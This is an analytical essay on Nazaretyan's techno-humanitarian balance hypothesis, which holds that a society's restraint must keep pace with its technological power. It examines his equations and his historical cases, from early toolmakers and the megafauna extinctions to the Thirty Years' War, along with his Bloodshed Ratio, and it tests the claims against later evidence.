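# Nazaretyan's techno-humanitarian balance hypothesis: power, self-restraint and civilizational collapse

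## What does the hypothesis claim, and where did it come from?

The techno-humanitarian balance hypothesis tries to explain why some societies survive their own technology and others do not. Its core claim is that the more powerful a society's tools and weapons become, the more cultural restraint it needs in using them. A society that gains power without the restraint to match tends to destroy itself, through war or damage to the land that feeds it. Akop Nazaretyan (1948–2019), a psychologist and historian at the Russian Academy of Sciences, worked on the idea for almost thirty years. He used it to explain the collapse of flourishing societies, humanity's passage through several great transitions, and a fall, by his reckoning, in the share of people killed by other people.

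Nazaretyan came to history from psychology. He wrote on crowds, panic and rumours, became a chief researcher at the Academy's Institute of Oriental Studies, headed a centre for "mega-history" and forecasting, and edited a journal of historical psychology. In a Russian-language obituary, *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция*, the physicist Alexander Panov (2019), who knew him well, traces the theory to a single question Nazaretyan wanted to answer: how could nature have produced the human mind when the second law of thermodynamics pushes everything towards disorder?

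### Big History and the price of order

That question led him to Big History, the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one process. The field developed in several countries at once in the 1980s and 1990s. The historian David Christian coined its English name, but Nazaretyan usually called it Universal History or Mega-History.

Nazaretyan (2005), in *Big (Universal) History Paradigm*, says that most Western versions of Big History used models of equilibrium and described evolution as flows of matter and energy, with the mind as a by-product. His own version drew on a line of thought more familiar in Russia, running from the philosopher Alexander Bogdanov in the 1910s to the biophysicist Ervin Bauer, who coined "sustainable non-equilibrium" in the 1930s, and the chemist Ilya Prigogine. On this view, a living thing keeps itself in an improbable state while its surroundings keep pushing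 it out. To stay there it must draw free energy from other systems, and it needs information to find that energy, so it has to get its bearings, foresee events and plan. In *Mega-Evolution and Big History*, Nazaretyan quotes with approval Prigogine's remark that "Equilibrium is blind". Minds are therefore among the causes of history, which is why Nazaretyan, a psychologist, could offer a theory of it.

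Nazaretyan treats society as a system of the same kind. *The Educational Potential of Synergetics* (Nazaretyan, 2014) defines culture as everything that keeps a society out of equilibrium, from tools to languages, myths and morality. Synergetics is the Russian and German name for the theory of self-organising systems. Erwin Schrödinger had argued in the 1940s that a system can maintain order only by increasing disorder elsewhere, and Nazaretyan infers that every society damages its surroundings to some degree. A society expands while resources are plentiful, but eventually it runs into shortages. This crisis is anthropogenic because the society's own activity caused it, although it appears to come from outside. If people cannot move away, the society either falls back to a simpler state or finds a way of living that produces more with less destruction.

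Panov (2023), in *Akop Nazaretyan's contributions to the big history research*, describes a "law of delayed dysfunction," under which any progressive step sooner or later leads to a new crisis, because the more complex system does more work and so burdens its environment more heavily. That crisis need not be the next one to occur. Farming rescued the hunters of the late Old Stone Age, who had killed off their large game, but millennia later it led to an agrarian crisis in medieval Europe. Other crises came in between, including the bloodshed that followed the spread of iron weapons.

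Thermodynamics supports this argument less than Nazaretyan and Panov suggest. Maintaining order always creates disorder somewhere else, but the Earth takes in sunlight and radiates waste heat into space, so that disorder need not take the form of exhausted soil or felled forests. Whether a society overruns its habitat depends on its population and its methods, neither of which is determined by physics. Delayed dysfunction is better supported as a generalisation from historical cases.

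### When the balance got its name

Nazaretyan published a first version of the law in his 1991 book *Intelligence in the Universe*, where he called it the "law of evolutionary correlations". Panov records this in a footnote to the obituary and adds that Nazaretyan later switched to "law of techno-humanitarian balance", though he sometimes called it a hypothesis. He had made the switch by 2003. In the one-page abstract *Technology and Psychology*, he cites three of his own works for the new name, the earliest being "Power and Wisdom: Toward a History of Social Behavior", published that year in the *Journal for the Theory of Social Behaviour*.

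Nazaretyan published several Russian books in or near that interval. The second edition of his book on aggression, morality and crises in world culture appeared in 1996. *Civilization Crises in the Context of Universal History* followed in 2001 and persuaded Panov. A 2005 article in English added an account of how restraint began among early humans, and *Anthropology of Violence and Culture of Self-Organization*, whose second edition came out in 2008, sets out the whole theory. *Book review* (Korotayev, 2008) summarizes that book briefly in English. Andrey Korotayev, an anthropologist who works on mathematical models of world history, disagrees with Nazaretyan about the Singularity, the date near the middle of this century on which the shrinking intervals between past transitions converge.

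### Lions, doves and the first tools

The theory starts from the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz's claim that the deadlier a species' natural weapons are, the stronger its instinctive inhibition against killing its own kind. Nazaretyan (2009), in *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes*, calls this match the "ethological balance" and retells Lorenz's regret that humans lack "the nature of the predator". On Lorenz's reasoning, we would have inherited a strong inhibition against killing one another if we had descended from lions, but we have hardly any because we descend from Australopithecus, a small ape-like creature with almost no natural weapons.

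Nazaretyan cites calculations by the biologist Edward O. Wilson showing that lions kill one another more often than humans do, relative to their numbers. He takes this as a measure of what culture has achieved, since lions have an instinctive inhibition against killing their own kind, live much farther apart, and must bite through a thick pelt, whereas a person can kill easily with a stone. But if lions kill each other that often, their inhibition is weaker than Lorenz supposed, and instinct and weapons were only loosely matched even before anyone made a tool.

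Nazaretyan next considers *Homo habilis*, the early toolmaker of Olduvai Gorge in East Africa. Stone choppers gave a harmless animal the power to kill with one blow, but its instincts did not change. Korotayev reports that Nazaretyan compared the result to a flock of "doves with hawk's beaks". Nazaretyan argues that killing within groups became so common that most groups died out, and he thinks this may be why few of the many lineages that reached the border between animal and human crossed it.

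Nazaretyan proposes that a kind of neurosis saved the survivors. Individuals who were unusually suggestible and prone to phobias came to fear the dead and their possible revenge. This fear would discourage killing within the group and encourage care for the sick and disabled, and he points to archaeological traces of such care in the early Palaeolithic. In the 2014 paper, he adds that people turned their aggression on outsiders. Korotayev fairly describes this part of the book as "rather hypothetical". A healed skeleton is evidence that somebody fed an injured companion, but ordinary attachment would explain that just as well as fear of the dead would.

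The later theory depends on this episode only for the claim that tools broke whatever natural protection early humans had, so that from then on only culture could restrain their violence. It does not depend on the part about ghosts.

### The law and its two readings

In the 2009 paper, Nazaretyan's law is that as a society's means of production and warfare grow more powerful, it needs "more advanced behavior-restraint" to preserve itself. His wording hardly changes in later work. Production technology matters as much as weaponry, since a society can wreck itself with ploughs and axes.

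Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, distinguishes the law from the hypothesis. The law is a regular relation he believes he has observed between a society's technological potential, the quality of its cultural regulation, and its ability to last. The hypothesis is that this relation has worked as a filter throughout history and prehistory, removing the societies that could not adapt to the power of their own tools. He did not always keep this distinction. In 2009 he granted that the law's universal character "remains hypothetical", and in 2014 he said he could formulate the law itself only as a hypothesis for the time being.

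Nazaretyan words the law as a condition. Survival requires restraint to match power, but the law doesn't imply that restraint will appear. Panov's 2023 formulation is bolder because it is a claim about what happens. Panov writes that cultural restriction of technology's destructive power "grows along the level of technology itself and evolves in parallel with it". Evidence that restraint stood still over the long run while technology advanced could directly refute this claim.

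Panov says only that the law of techno-humanitarian balance has held so far for the planet as a whole. He does not assume that wisdom will always arrive in time. According to his slides, destructive power grows faster than the restraints on it, a crisis breaks out when the gap becomes too wide, and a severe enough violation of the law could now end civilization.

The filter explains how both readings can fit the same past. Suppose many societies acquire new weapons, but only a few develop the restraint to live with them, and the rest vanish. Anyone who later studies the survivors will see restraint rising in step with power, even though in most societies it did not. Because this pattern would describe only the survivors, it would give no particular society a reason to expect its own restraint to keep pace.

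The conditional reading has its own weakness. If survival is the only evidence that a society had enough restraint, the law is circular and no case could disprove it. Nazaretyan saw the need for an independent check and derived one. If the filter works, his Bloodshed Ratio, which is deliberate killings as a share of population, should not have risen as weapons improved.

### The two equations

Nazaretyan also put the law into symbols. He separates internal sustainability, a society's ability to avoid catastrophes of its own making, from external sustainability, its ability to withstand shocks from nature or from other societies. With R for the quality of cultural regulation and T for technological potential, internal sustainability is

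S_i = f₁(R) / f₂(T), where T > 0.

T has to exceed zero because a group with no technology is a herd governed by biology. When T is very small, crude regulation is enough. Nazaretyan's example is the infanticide by which some Palaeolithic peoples held their numbers down. When R far exceeds T, the society is stable to the point of stagnation. He cites Confucian China, where he says inventions went into toys and household comforts. When T grows without a matching rise in R, an anthropogenic crisis becomes more likely.

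External sustainability moves the other way:

S_e = g(T…),

where g rises with T and the dots leave room for other factors. In support Nazaretyan cites figures on natural hazards, which do more economic damage in technologically advanced countries but kill fewer people there. A more powerful society thus has less to fear from drought or nomads, and more to fear from its own public moods and its leaders' mistakes. It becomes, in his phrase, less "fool-proof". He concludes that self-made crises must account for a growing share of all crises as history goes on.

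A toy example with invented numbers shows how the first equation behaves. It leaves out both functions, so sustainability is R divided by T. A society with R = 10 and T = 5 scores 2. If its technology doubles to T = 10, the score drops to 1. If its judgement also deteriorates and R falls to 8, the score is 0.8.

The real equation cannot produce even this much, because Nazaretyan did not specify f₁ and f₂ in the 2009 paper. He wrote that their definition, the structure of the indices and the methods of measurement were "under consideration". Five years later he was still refining them with a team that included historians, anthropologists, a biophysicist and mathematicians. The team also hoped to combine the two kinds of sustainability in one formula. In the 2017 paper the equation appears again, with both functions still undefined.

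The result depends heavily on the unspecified functions f₁ and f₂. If f₁(R) equals R and technology doubles, regulation has to improve by about 41 per cent to hold the score steady when f₂ is the square root of T, but it has to quadruple when f₂ is the square of T. Nazaretyan estimates that the human capacity to concentrate and release energy grew by twelve or thirteen orders of magnitude between the stone axe and the nuclear warhead. If T stands for that capacity in the simple ratio of the toy example, restraint would have had to grow at least a trillionfold to keep up. Either f₂ flattens out drastically or f₁ climbs very steeply, and no one can say which without the functions. The equation can't produce a forecast because it specifies only the direction of the two influences.

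Measuring R raises a different difficulty. In 2009 Nazaretyan gives it at least three components:

- the complexity of the society's organisation
- the complexity of the information its culture holds
- the cognitive complexity of the average individual, meaning roughly how many independent dimensions a person uses in judging people and events

He hoped to take the first two from work in anthropology and the third from psychosemantics, a branch of experimental psychology that maps how people sort concepts. All three measure complexity, not restraint. When he explains cultural regulation in words, as in the abstract *Technology and Psychology*, he refers to law and order, values and norms. A highly organised state with an educated population may have those, or it may use its organisation to kill more efficiently. Organisation and information also tend to grow with technology, so an index built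 from them could rise with T even if nobody had become more restrained.

The 2009 paper also contains a slip. Nazaretyan defines internal sustainability as the ability to avoid self-made catastrophes, but proposes estimating it by the number of catastrophes per head of population, which rises as sustainability falls. Inverting the ratio to people per catastrophe would fix the direction, but a society would then look more sustainable merely by having more people. In 2017 he keeps the definition and drops the measure.

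### Why restraint can fail just as power grows

In the toy example, R fell after T had risen. Nazaretyan's explanation for this fall is the most psychological part of his theory. He holds that the imbalance reinforces itself, because new power both exceeds the old restraint and produces a state of mind that weakens it. He called people in this state *Homo prae-crisimos*, pre-crisis man, and claimed to find them in cultures that otherwise had little in common.

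In Nazaretyan's account, collapse begins with success. Bacteria in a closed dish multiply until they suffocate in their own waste. Human communities normally behave less simply, he says, because custom and law restrain them where the environment no longer does. A new technology that overpowers those customs lets a society expand almost as freely as the bacteria. People also have an impulse to expand that bacteria lack, because human wants grow as soon as people satisfy them.

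Easy expansion makes people feel that they can do anything and that anything is allowed. They treat nature and their neighbours as limitless resources, and each success makes them impatient for another. This creates an appetite for "small victorious wars" against enemies who resist just enough to make victory satisfying. In time, the search for such enemies becomes an end in itself. Nazaretyan calls this mood "catastrophophilia", a word he borrows from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, and illustrates it with photographs of cheering crowds in Petrograd, Berlin, Vienna and Paris in August 1914.

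Nazaretyan draws on laboratory psychology to argue that excitement then damages thinking. People strive harder as a goal gets closer. By the Yerkes–Dodson law, strong motivation improves performance on simple tasks, but too much of it harms performance on complicated ones. Experiments by the Russian psychologist Viktor Petrenko found that emotional tension reduces cognitive complexity, so people judge things along fewer dimensions and hard problems look easy to them. Cognitive complexity is the third component of R, and Nazaretyan considers it the quickest to change. The numerator of his equation therefore shrinks as the denominator grows, and leaders make rash decisions about a society that has just become harder to run.

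For the last stage he uses a theory of revolution by the American scholar James Davies (Nazaretyan spells the name Davis). In this theory, revolutions tend to follow a period of improvement. Living standards and freedoms rise, and expectations rise with them. Then something checks the improvement, often population growth or a war that people had expected to win quickly, but expectations keep rising. The gap between what people expect and what they get becomes humiliating. They look for someone to blame, and aggression that finds no outlet abroad turns inward. Nazaretyan says that he applied the model to states, whole civilizations and even political parties, and that it fitted them all.

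Nazaretyan concludes that an observer could diagnose a coming crisis from psychological symptoms while the economic and political signs still point to prosperity. His account is more persuasive than the evidence for it. The experiments concern individuals doing set tasks, and he applies their results to whole societies by analogy. He also already knew how his historical episodes ended. To show that euphoria gives warning of disaster, he would also have to count the confident, expanding societies that came to no harm, which the 2009 paper does not do.

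Nazaretyan explains how restraint can recover by distinguishing menace from danger, a distinction Korotayev reports from the 2008 book. A menace is anything that could do damage, and danger is the size of the menace relative to people's readiness to meet it. A new weapon is most dangerous while it is still unfamiliar. After a period of disasters, people acquire what Nazaretyan calls an adequate sense of menace, and the same weapon may then even protect life by deterring its own use. Many societies do not survive that period. Nazaretyan holds that anthropogenic crises usually end in collapse, and he counts only seven occasions since the first stone tools when people overcame such a crisis and entered a new epoch.

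## Do past crises and collapses fit the pattern?

Nazaretyan based his law on historical cases, chiefly seven turning points at which he thought people had overcome a crisis they had caused. In the 2009 paper, he puts all seven names in quotation marks because not every scholar accepts them.

| Turning point | Technology | Crisis | New restraint or way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palaeolithic, 2.5–1.2 million years ago | Stone choppers | Killing within groups | Fear of the dead, care for the disabled |
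| Upper Palaeolithic, 40,000–35,000 years ago | The Neanderthals' tools, perhaps fire | Unclear; the Neanderthals die out | Fuller language, pictures |
| Neolithic, 10th–8th millennia BC | Spear-throwers, bows, traps | Loss of large game, fighting between tribes | Farming; tribute in place of extermination |
| Urban, 5th–3rd millennia BC | Bronze tools | Population growth, competition for fertile land | Writing, the first legal documents |
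| Axial, mid-first millennium BC | Iron weapons | Mass slaughter in battle | Conscience, universal ideas of good and evil |
| Industrial, 18th–19th centuries | More productive farming, firearms | Deforestation, epidemics, war | Humanism, equal rights, less wasteful production |
| Information, from the mid-20th century | Nuclear weapons, heavy industry | Danger of war and pollution on a planetary scale | Unfinished |

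The evidence is much thinner for some of these cases than for others. Nazaretyan infers a crisis among the Neanderthals from their outcome, since they held their own against early modern humans for at least 150,000 years and then lost. He writes that "We have to assume" a deep crisis in their culture, and he offers two possible explanations. Either they had many tools but little ritual and fell into uncontrolled aggression, or they burned so much vegetation that they ruined the local biodiversity. He finds that both explanations fit his law, but if the law fits either one equally well, it gives no reason to think that such a crisis happened at all.

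### Where the way out comes from

According to Nazaretyan's rule of redundant variety, the solution to a crisis comes from something that already existed on the margins, where it was useless or even slightly harmful. Nazaretyan (2010), in *Life's Meaning as a Global Problem of Modernity*, illustrates the rule with cyanobacteria, the microbes that dominated early life. Their waste oxygen built up until it poisoned them, and oxygen-breathing organisms took over. Panov applies the rule to farming. Late Old Stone Age hunters had already tamed dogs and begun to grow plants, mainly for ritual, and these practices became a livelihood only when the game ran out. The rule implies that a region with many different cultures has a better chance of surviving a crisis than a uniform one.

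Almost every innovation is rare before it is common, so in this form the rule explains little. In 2009 Nazaretyan claimed more boldly that the transformation depended on groups whom others had "neglected and despised". His own examples do not support this. His list of the Axial Age's new thinkers and leaders includes Cyrus, king of Persia, and the Indian emperor Ashoka, and the Buddha was by tradition a ruler's son. Nazaretyan also held that too much variety at the lower levels of a system destroys the higher ones. Without a measure of the right amount, a historian could use variety to explain either survival or collapse.

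### The first toolmakers

The earliest case, in which fear of the dead saved a few groups of toolmakers, assumes that their ancestors had been harmless, but they may not have been. Michael Wilson, Christophe Boesch, Barbara Fruth and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies than human impacts*, compiled 152 known or suspected killings by chimpanzees, which use no weapons and usually attack in groups. Apes can therefore kill their own kind without stone tools. This does not settle how Australopithecus behaved, because bonobos, which are just as closely related to us, hardly ever kill one another.

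Tools also seem to be older than Nazaretyan's crisis. *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3* (Harmand et al., 2015) describes flaked stones from Kenya that predate the oldest known fossils of our genus by about half a million years. Direct traces of killing and of funerary behaviour appear much later. One of the oldest clear signs of a killing is a skull from Sima de los Huesos in Spain, about 430,000 years old, with two similar fractures from blows. The oldest burials that archaeologists widely accept date from little more than 100,000 years ago. No physical evidence from the time of *Homo habilis* points to an epidemic of murder or to a fear of ghosts that followed it, though the fossils are too few to rule them out.

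### The hunters who ran out of game

The crisis of the Upper Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, is Nazaretyan's best case, because the animals did disappear. By Nazaretyan's figures, better weapons and traps helped the world's population grow to between four and seven million, close to the limit when each person needed 10 to 20 square kilometres for food. Hunters also killed far more than they ate. He cites mass graveyards of animals with much of the meat untouched, and Siberian dwellings that each contained the bones of 30 to 40 adult mammoths. Up to 90 per cent of large animals vanished, tribes fought over what remained, and the population of the middle latitudes fell to a fraction of its former size.

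Some tribes then took up farming. Nazaretyan considers this a mental change as well as an economic one, since a person who buries edible grain or feeds an animal instead of eating it has to think much further ahead. Relations between tribes changed too. Warriors found that they gained more by protecting farmers and taking part of the harvest than by killing them, and the farmers preferred to give up that share rather than flee or fight a hopeless battle.

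Nazaretyan thought that overkill, the theory that hunters wiped out the large animals, "hardly has an alternative". One of his reasons, still among the strongest, was that these species had survived some twenty earlier climate swings. Jens-Christian Svenning and colleagues (2024) reviewed the worldwide evidence in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* and also concluded that people were the main cause. Others disagree about particular regions. Mathew Stewart, Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt (2021) reported a contrary finding in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines in North America*. In *Late Quaternary dynamics of Arctic biota from ancient environmental genomics*, Yucheng Wang and colleagues (2021) used DNA from Arctic soils to argue that wetter ground and changing vegetation wiped out the last mammoths. Few researchers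 now deny that hunters played a role, but they still disagree about how large it was, especially in northern Eurasia and North America.

Nazaretyan's other main argument has become less convincing. He wrote that mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until the first people arrived about 4,000 years ago, but the earliest human traces found there are a few centuries younger than the last known mammoth. Mammoth-bone houses are also weak evidence of slaughter, because builders could have collected the bones of animals that had died long before.

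Even if hunters killed off the game, this may not have driven people to farm. Miikka Tallavaara and colleagues (2015), in *Human population dynamics in Europe over the Last Glacial Maximum*, estimated that Europe had about 130,000 inhabitants at the coldest point, 23,000 years ago, and about 410,000 ten thousand years later. By their estimates, the population fell with the cold and tripled as the climate warmed, when Nazaretyan's crisis should have been deepening. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger (2001), in *Was agriculture impossible during the Pleistocene but mandatory during the Holocene?*, explain the timing more simply, arguing that the ice-age climate was too dry, too unstable and too poor in carbon dioxide for farming to last.

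Nazaretyan's own claims about Australia create a problem for his hypothesis. In the 2009 paper he includes it among the places where large animals died out after people arrived, but he also says that Aboriginal Australians kept their old way of life because they never reached the Upper Palaeolithic crisis. If losing the large animals caused the crisis, Australia should have had one, tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

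Genetics has overturned Nazaretyan's account of how farming spread. Relying on a 2001 book, he wrote that most Europeans descend from local hunters who had adopted farming, and he called this the first victory of a progressive idea that did not involve physically removing the people who held the old one. Ancient DNA has since shown that farmers from Anatolia moved into Europe and largely replaced the hunters, though the two populations also mixed. Wolfgang Haak and colleagues (2015), in *Massive migration from the steppe was a source for Indo-European languages in Europe*, documented another large influx of people. Early farmers did not give up extermination either. At Talheim in Germany, around 5000 BC, attackers killed 34 men, women and children and threw them into a pit.

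### Iron weapons and the Axial Age

The philosopher Karl Jaspers gave the name Axial Age to the centuries around 500 BC, when the Hebrew prophets, Socrates, the Buddha and Confucius taught in societies that had little contact with one another. Jaspers could not explain why they appeared at about the same time. Nazaretyan attributes the timing to the spread of iron weapons. Bronze weapons were expensive and heavy, so small groups of strong professionals did the fighting. Iron became widespread from the 12th and 11th centuries BC, and it was cheap enough for rulers to arm the whole male population, but people's values did not change as fast. Kings carved boasts to their gods about the enemies they had killed and the towns they had burned, and the most advanced states were losing men so quickly that their survival was in doubt.

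On this account, the new thinkers supplied the missing restraint. People began to answer to conscience as well as to the gods, and to see enemies as human beings. Nazaretyan's example is *The Persians* by Aeschylus, a Greek tragedy that shows a war from the side of the defeated. Commanders came to value the aim of a campaign above the number of dead, and relied more on intelligence and propaganda. When Cyrus took Babylon in 539 BC, he announced that he had come to defend its people and gods against their own bad king.

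China does not fit the claim that iron weapons led to new ethics. Confucius died in 479 BC, before iron weapons were common there, and the soldiers of the Terracotta Army, buried more than two centuries later, carried mostly bronze ones. Chinese warfare also became deadlier after Confucius. In the 4th century BC the state of Qin began to reward soldiers with rank for the heads they took, so the number of victims was still a measure of success. Amélie Kuhrt (1983), in *The Cyrus Cylinder and Achaemenid Imperial Policy*, showed that Cyrus's proclamation followed a Mesopotamian pattern that Assyrian kings had already used.

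In *A Systematic Assessment of "Axial Age" Proposals Using Global Comparative Historical Evidence*, Daniel Mullins, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues (2018) tested parts of this story with Seshat, a databank that codes the institutions, beliefs and technologies of past societies century by century. They looked for the traits that scholars regard as axial, such as moral norms that bind rulers too. Many appeared hundreds or even thousands of years before the supposed Axial Age, and outside the regions usually associated with it. The case for iron as the cause is weaker if there was no single axial moment.

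In a study using Seshat data, *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2019) reported that gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had grown large. They retracted the paper in 2021, after critics showed that the analysis had treated missing evidence of such beliefs as evidence that nobody held them. A later Seshat study, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Peter Turchin and colleagues, 2023), found that warfare between groups, measured largely by military technology, helped to drive the spread of these religions. This gives some support to Nazaretyan, who proposed a similar link from deadlier weapons to stricter morals. The study did not examine whether the stricter morals then reduced the killing.

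### Europe's farms and the Thirty Years' War

Nazaretyan dates Europe's agrarian crisis from the 12th century to the 18th. Better farming fed more people, who cleared the forests, crowded into dirty cities and fought bloodier wars. The Black Death killed more than a third of the population in the 14th century but only interrupted the trend. The low point was the Thirty Years' War of 1618–1648. He says, without giving a source, that artillery and other firearms killed "about 80–90 %" of the adult men of Central Europe during the war.

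The Thirty Years' War cannot have killed 80 to 90 per cent of adult men. Modern estimates of the population loss in the Holy Roman Empire, where most of the fighting took place, run from about 15 to 35 per cent, and Peter Wilson, in *Europe's Tragedy* (2009), favours the lower end. If adult men made up 30 per cent of the population, the death of 80 to 90 per cent of them would have reduced it by 24 to 27 per cent. That exceeds the total loss in the lower estimates and leaves little room for anyone else in the higher ones. Yet most of the dead were victims of epidemics and hunger, which killed women and children too. The war was still a catastrophe, in which some districts lost half their people or more.

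Outside causes also matter more than Nazaretyan allows. Overcrowding made Europeans more vulnerable to plague, but the disease reached Europe from Asia. Bruce Campbell's *The Great Transition* (2016) attributes the late medieval crisis to a combination of disease, a worsening climate and social strain.

Nazaretyan attributes the recovery to a change in how people thought. He writes that the Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, spared Europe the worst religious wars for two and a half centuries, while humanism, belief in progress and respect for education prepared the way for industry. He cites estimates that adult literacy in Western Europe was at most half the level in the leading Asian countries around the year 1000, but more than three times that level on the eve of industrialisation. But industry began in Britain, which the Thirty Years' War had barely touched.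 In *The Great Divergence*, Kenneth Pomeranz (2000) gives more weight to accessible coal and American land, both of which Nazaretyan treats as partial relief.

Other people already owned that land, and Nazaretyan acknowledges that Europeans spread their enlightenment "with fire and sword". He also acknowledges that they lost only 106,000 soldiers in the colonial wars of the 19th century, while millions of the people they attacked died. By his own account, Europe escaped its crisis partly by expanding into other people's land. Since his proposed law is about restraint, it needs an explanation of why this expansion counts as restoring the balance.

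### The tribe with American carbines

In all these cases, the effect came centuries or more after the cause. Nazaretyan also describes a faster collapse, that of a "Paleolithic" tribe of Mountain Khmers who obtained American carbines during the Vietnam War. They learned to use the guns, wiped out the local animals and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains and disappeared. He concedes that such cases look artificial, since the weapons came from outside and the tribe skipped several stages of history, but he values them because their causes are easy to see.

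The story is poorly sourced. Nazaretyan cites a seven-page 1994 Russian article by S. A. Pegov and Yu. G. Puzachenko on society and nature on the eve of the 21st century. He names no village, year or witness, and does not say which of the many highland peoples he means.

The label "Paleolithic" is almost certainly wrong. The Soviet ethnographer Ya. V. Chesnov (1966), in *Традиционные формы хозяйства горных кхмеров Южного Вьетнама*, surveyed the traditional economy of South Vietnam's Mountain Khmer peoples. Most of them grew rice on land cleared with axes and fire, and hunted with crossbows that shot iron-tipped, often poisoned arrows. One people, the Stieng, also had guns, many very old, which they reserved for hunting elephants, rhinoceroses and wild cattle. Chesnov mentions a few small groups who lived mainly by hunting and gathering, so a tribe of hunters is possible. Even the But, the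 group of this kind he describes in most detail, hunted with crossbows and spears.

A better-documented case comes from across the border in Cambodia. Mongabay's *War and conservation in Cambodia* (2009) describes research by Colby Loucks and Michael Mascia of the conservation organisation WWF, who interviewed people in six villages in the eastern province of Kratie about 18 animal species. Before the 1970s these villagers hunted with crossbows, because guns were illegal or hard to get. Then the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled the country from 1975 to 1979, gave them guns and paid them to hunt meat for soldiers at the front. Fourteen of the 18 species declined, and five vanished from the area, including the Asian elephant and the Siamese crocodile.

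Modern guns can empty a forest of animals within a generation. But the villagers did not exterminate one another, and they were still there to be interviewed in the 2000s. Restraint failed because an armed movement ordered the hunting and, after the war, traders kept it going by buying the animals for markets in Cambodia and abroad. Nazaretyan's idea that new power intoxicates people who have a Stone Age psychology adds nothing to this explanation.

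### Could any collapse count against the law?

In practice, the hypothesis risks being circular because Nazaretyan had no measure of restraint apart from a society's fate. Panov names Hitler's Germany as a system that violated the balance and dropped out of history. Stalin's Soviet Union also combined heavy industry with mass killing, but it won the Second World War and lasted until 1991. Someone scoring both countries on restraint in 1939 would have struggled to predict which would survive.

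Nazaretyan also chose his cases after the fact. All states end sooner or later, and technology has advanced for most of history, so some new tool or weapon will precede almost any collapse. A test of his hypothesis has to compare the risk of collapse after a leap in technology with the risk at other times. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Marten Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) provides the kind of baseline such a test needs. In its sample of more than 300 premodern states, the risk of ending rose over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. For the data to support Nazaretyan, states that had just gained much more powerful technology would have to fall sooner than others of the same age, unless they had also gained in restraint.

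Nazaretyan grants that some societies fell to external forces, but calls such cases "less interesting for our subject". He holds that invasions and epidemics usually finished off societies that had already ruined themselves, much as a virus kills a weakened body. He applies this even to the Americas, where he sees signs that the advanced societies were in a deep crisis of overpopulation when Europeans arrived. But smallpox would have killed huge numbers there whatever their values, because nobody had immunity to it. If every invasion or epidemic is treated as proof that a society was already weak, none can count against the theory.

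Some of these objections have an answer. Nazaretyan had already called the law's universality hypothetical, and in 2010 he described the law as an "empirical generalization" from case studies. He also drew testable consequences from it: killing should not rise relative to population as weapons improve, self-made crises should make up a growing share of all crises, and a new weapon should be deadliest while it is unfamiliar. Panov calls the theory a reliable foundation, but also "rather approximate" and in need of "some critical analysis".

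A fair test would score technology and restraint separately, at fixed dates, before anyone looked at what happened next. Measures of restraint could include legal limits on rulers, the treatment of captives and rules for the use of forests and pasture. Nazaretyan's hypothesis would lose support if societies with powerful technology and low restraint scores lasted as long as other societies, or if many collapses occurred without earlier growth in technology.

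### A rival explanation: complexity that stops paying

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) explains the same events without appealing to morals or moods. Societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, roads and rules, which people have to pay for. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones cost more and achieve less. Eventually a society spends so much on maintaining itself that it has no reserve for the next bad harvest or invasion, and many of its members may be better off if it breaks up. In Rome, one of his main examples, plunder paid for the early conquests, but later emperors had to support a larger army and administration from farm taxes, and they debased the silver coinage to cover the shortfall.

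Tainter and Nazaretyan agree that solving one problem tends to create the next, but they disagree about the effect of complexity. Nazaretyan counted the complexity of a society's organisation as part of its cultural regulation, so more of it should make a society less likely to destroy itself. Tainter thought more of it eventually makes a society fragile. The fall of the western Roman Empire fits Tainter better, because the late empire had an elaborate administration, a sophisticated body of law and a religion that preached mercy, and no great leap in weapons or farming came shortly before the fall. Nazaretyan's account is stronger where a new technology did come first and people destroyed the resources they lived on, as some hunters of large animals probably did.

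## Did killing become rarer as weapons became deadlier?

Nazaretyan's best answer to the charge of circularity was to count the people killed. He predicted that killing should not rise relative to population as weapons improve. In 2014, he presented this prediction as a test in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, a surprising consequence that the facts could contradict. He believed that the share of people killed had fallen.

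The test is lenient because Nazaretyan allows for surges of killing during great crises, such as the early Iron Age and the period from the 12th to the 17th century AD. One terrible century therefore cannot refute him. Only a rise in killing over millennia could, and there are no death counts for most of that time.

### The Bloodshed Ratio

Nazaretyan's index for a century is

BR = (war deaths + deaths from repression + deaths from everyday violence) / (p₁ + p₂ + p₃),

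where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the populations in the first, fiftieth and hundredth years. The three dates stand for three generations.

In the 2009 paper, Nazaretyan puts the war deaths of the 20th century at 100–120 million, or 1.0–1.2 per cent of a summed population of about 10.1 billion. The historian Eric Hobsbawm's figure of 187 million, which Nazaretyan dismisses as biased, would raise the share to almost 1.9 per cent. For the 19th century, Nazaretyan divides 35 million deaths by 3 billion people, which also gives about 1.2 per cent.

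The figure of 3 billion is too low by his own formula. The world had roughly 1 billion people in 1800, 1.3 billion in 1850 and 1.6 billion in 1900, which add up to 3.9 billion and reduce the ratio to 0.9 per cent. But the figure of 35 million deaths may also be too low, since the Taiping Rebellion in China alone killed perhaps 20 to 30 million people. These numbers cannot show whether the share killed in war rose or fell between the two centuries.

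The denominator is roughly three times the average population, so a ratio of 1 per cent means about 30 deaths per 100,000 people each year. The ratio also depends heavily on population growth. About 6 billion of the 10.1 billion is the population in 2000, but most of the war deaths occurred by 1945, when the world population was much smaller. Nazaretyan attributes more than 70 million of the century's war deaths to Europe. Measured against the world population of 1900–1950, those deaths alone come to more than 2 per cent on the same annual scale.

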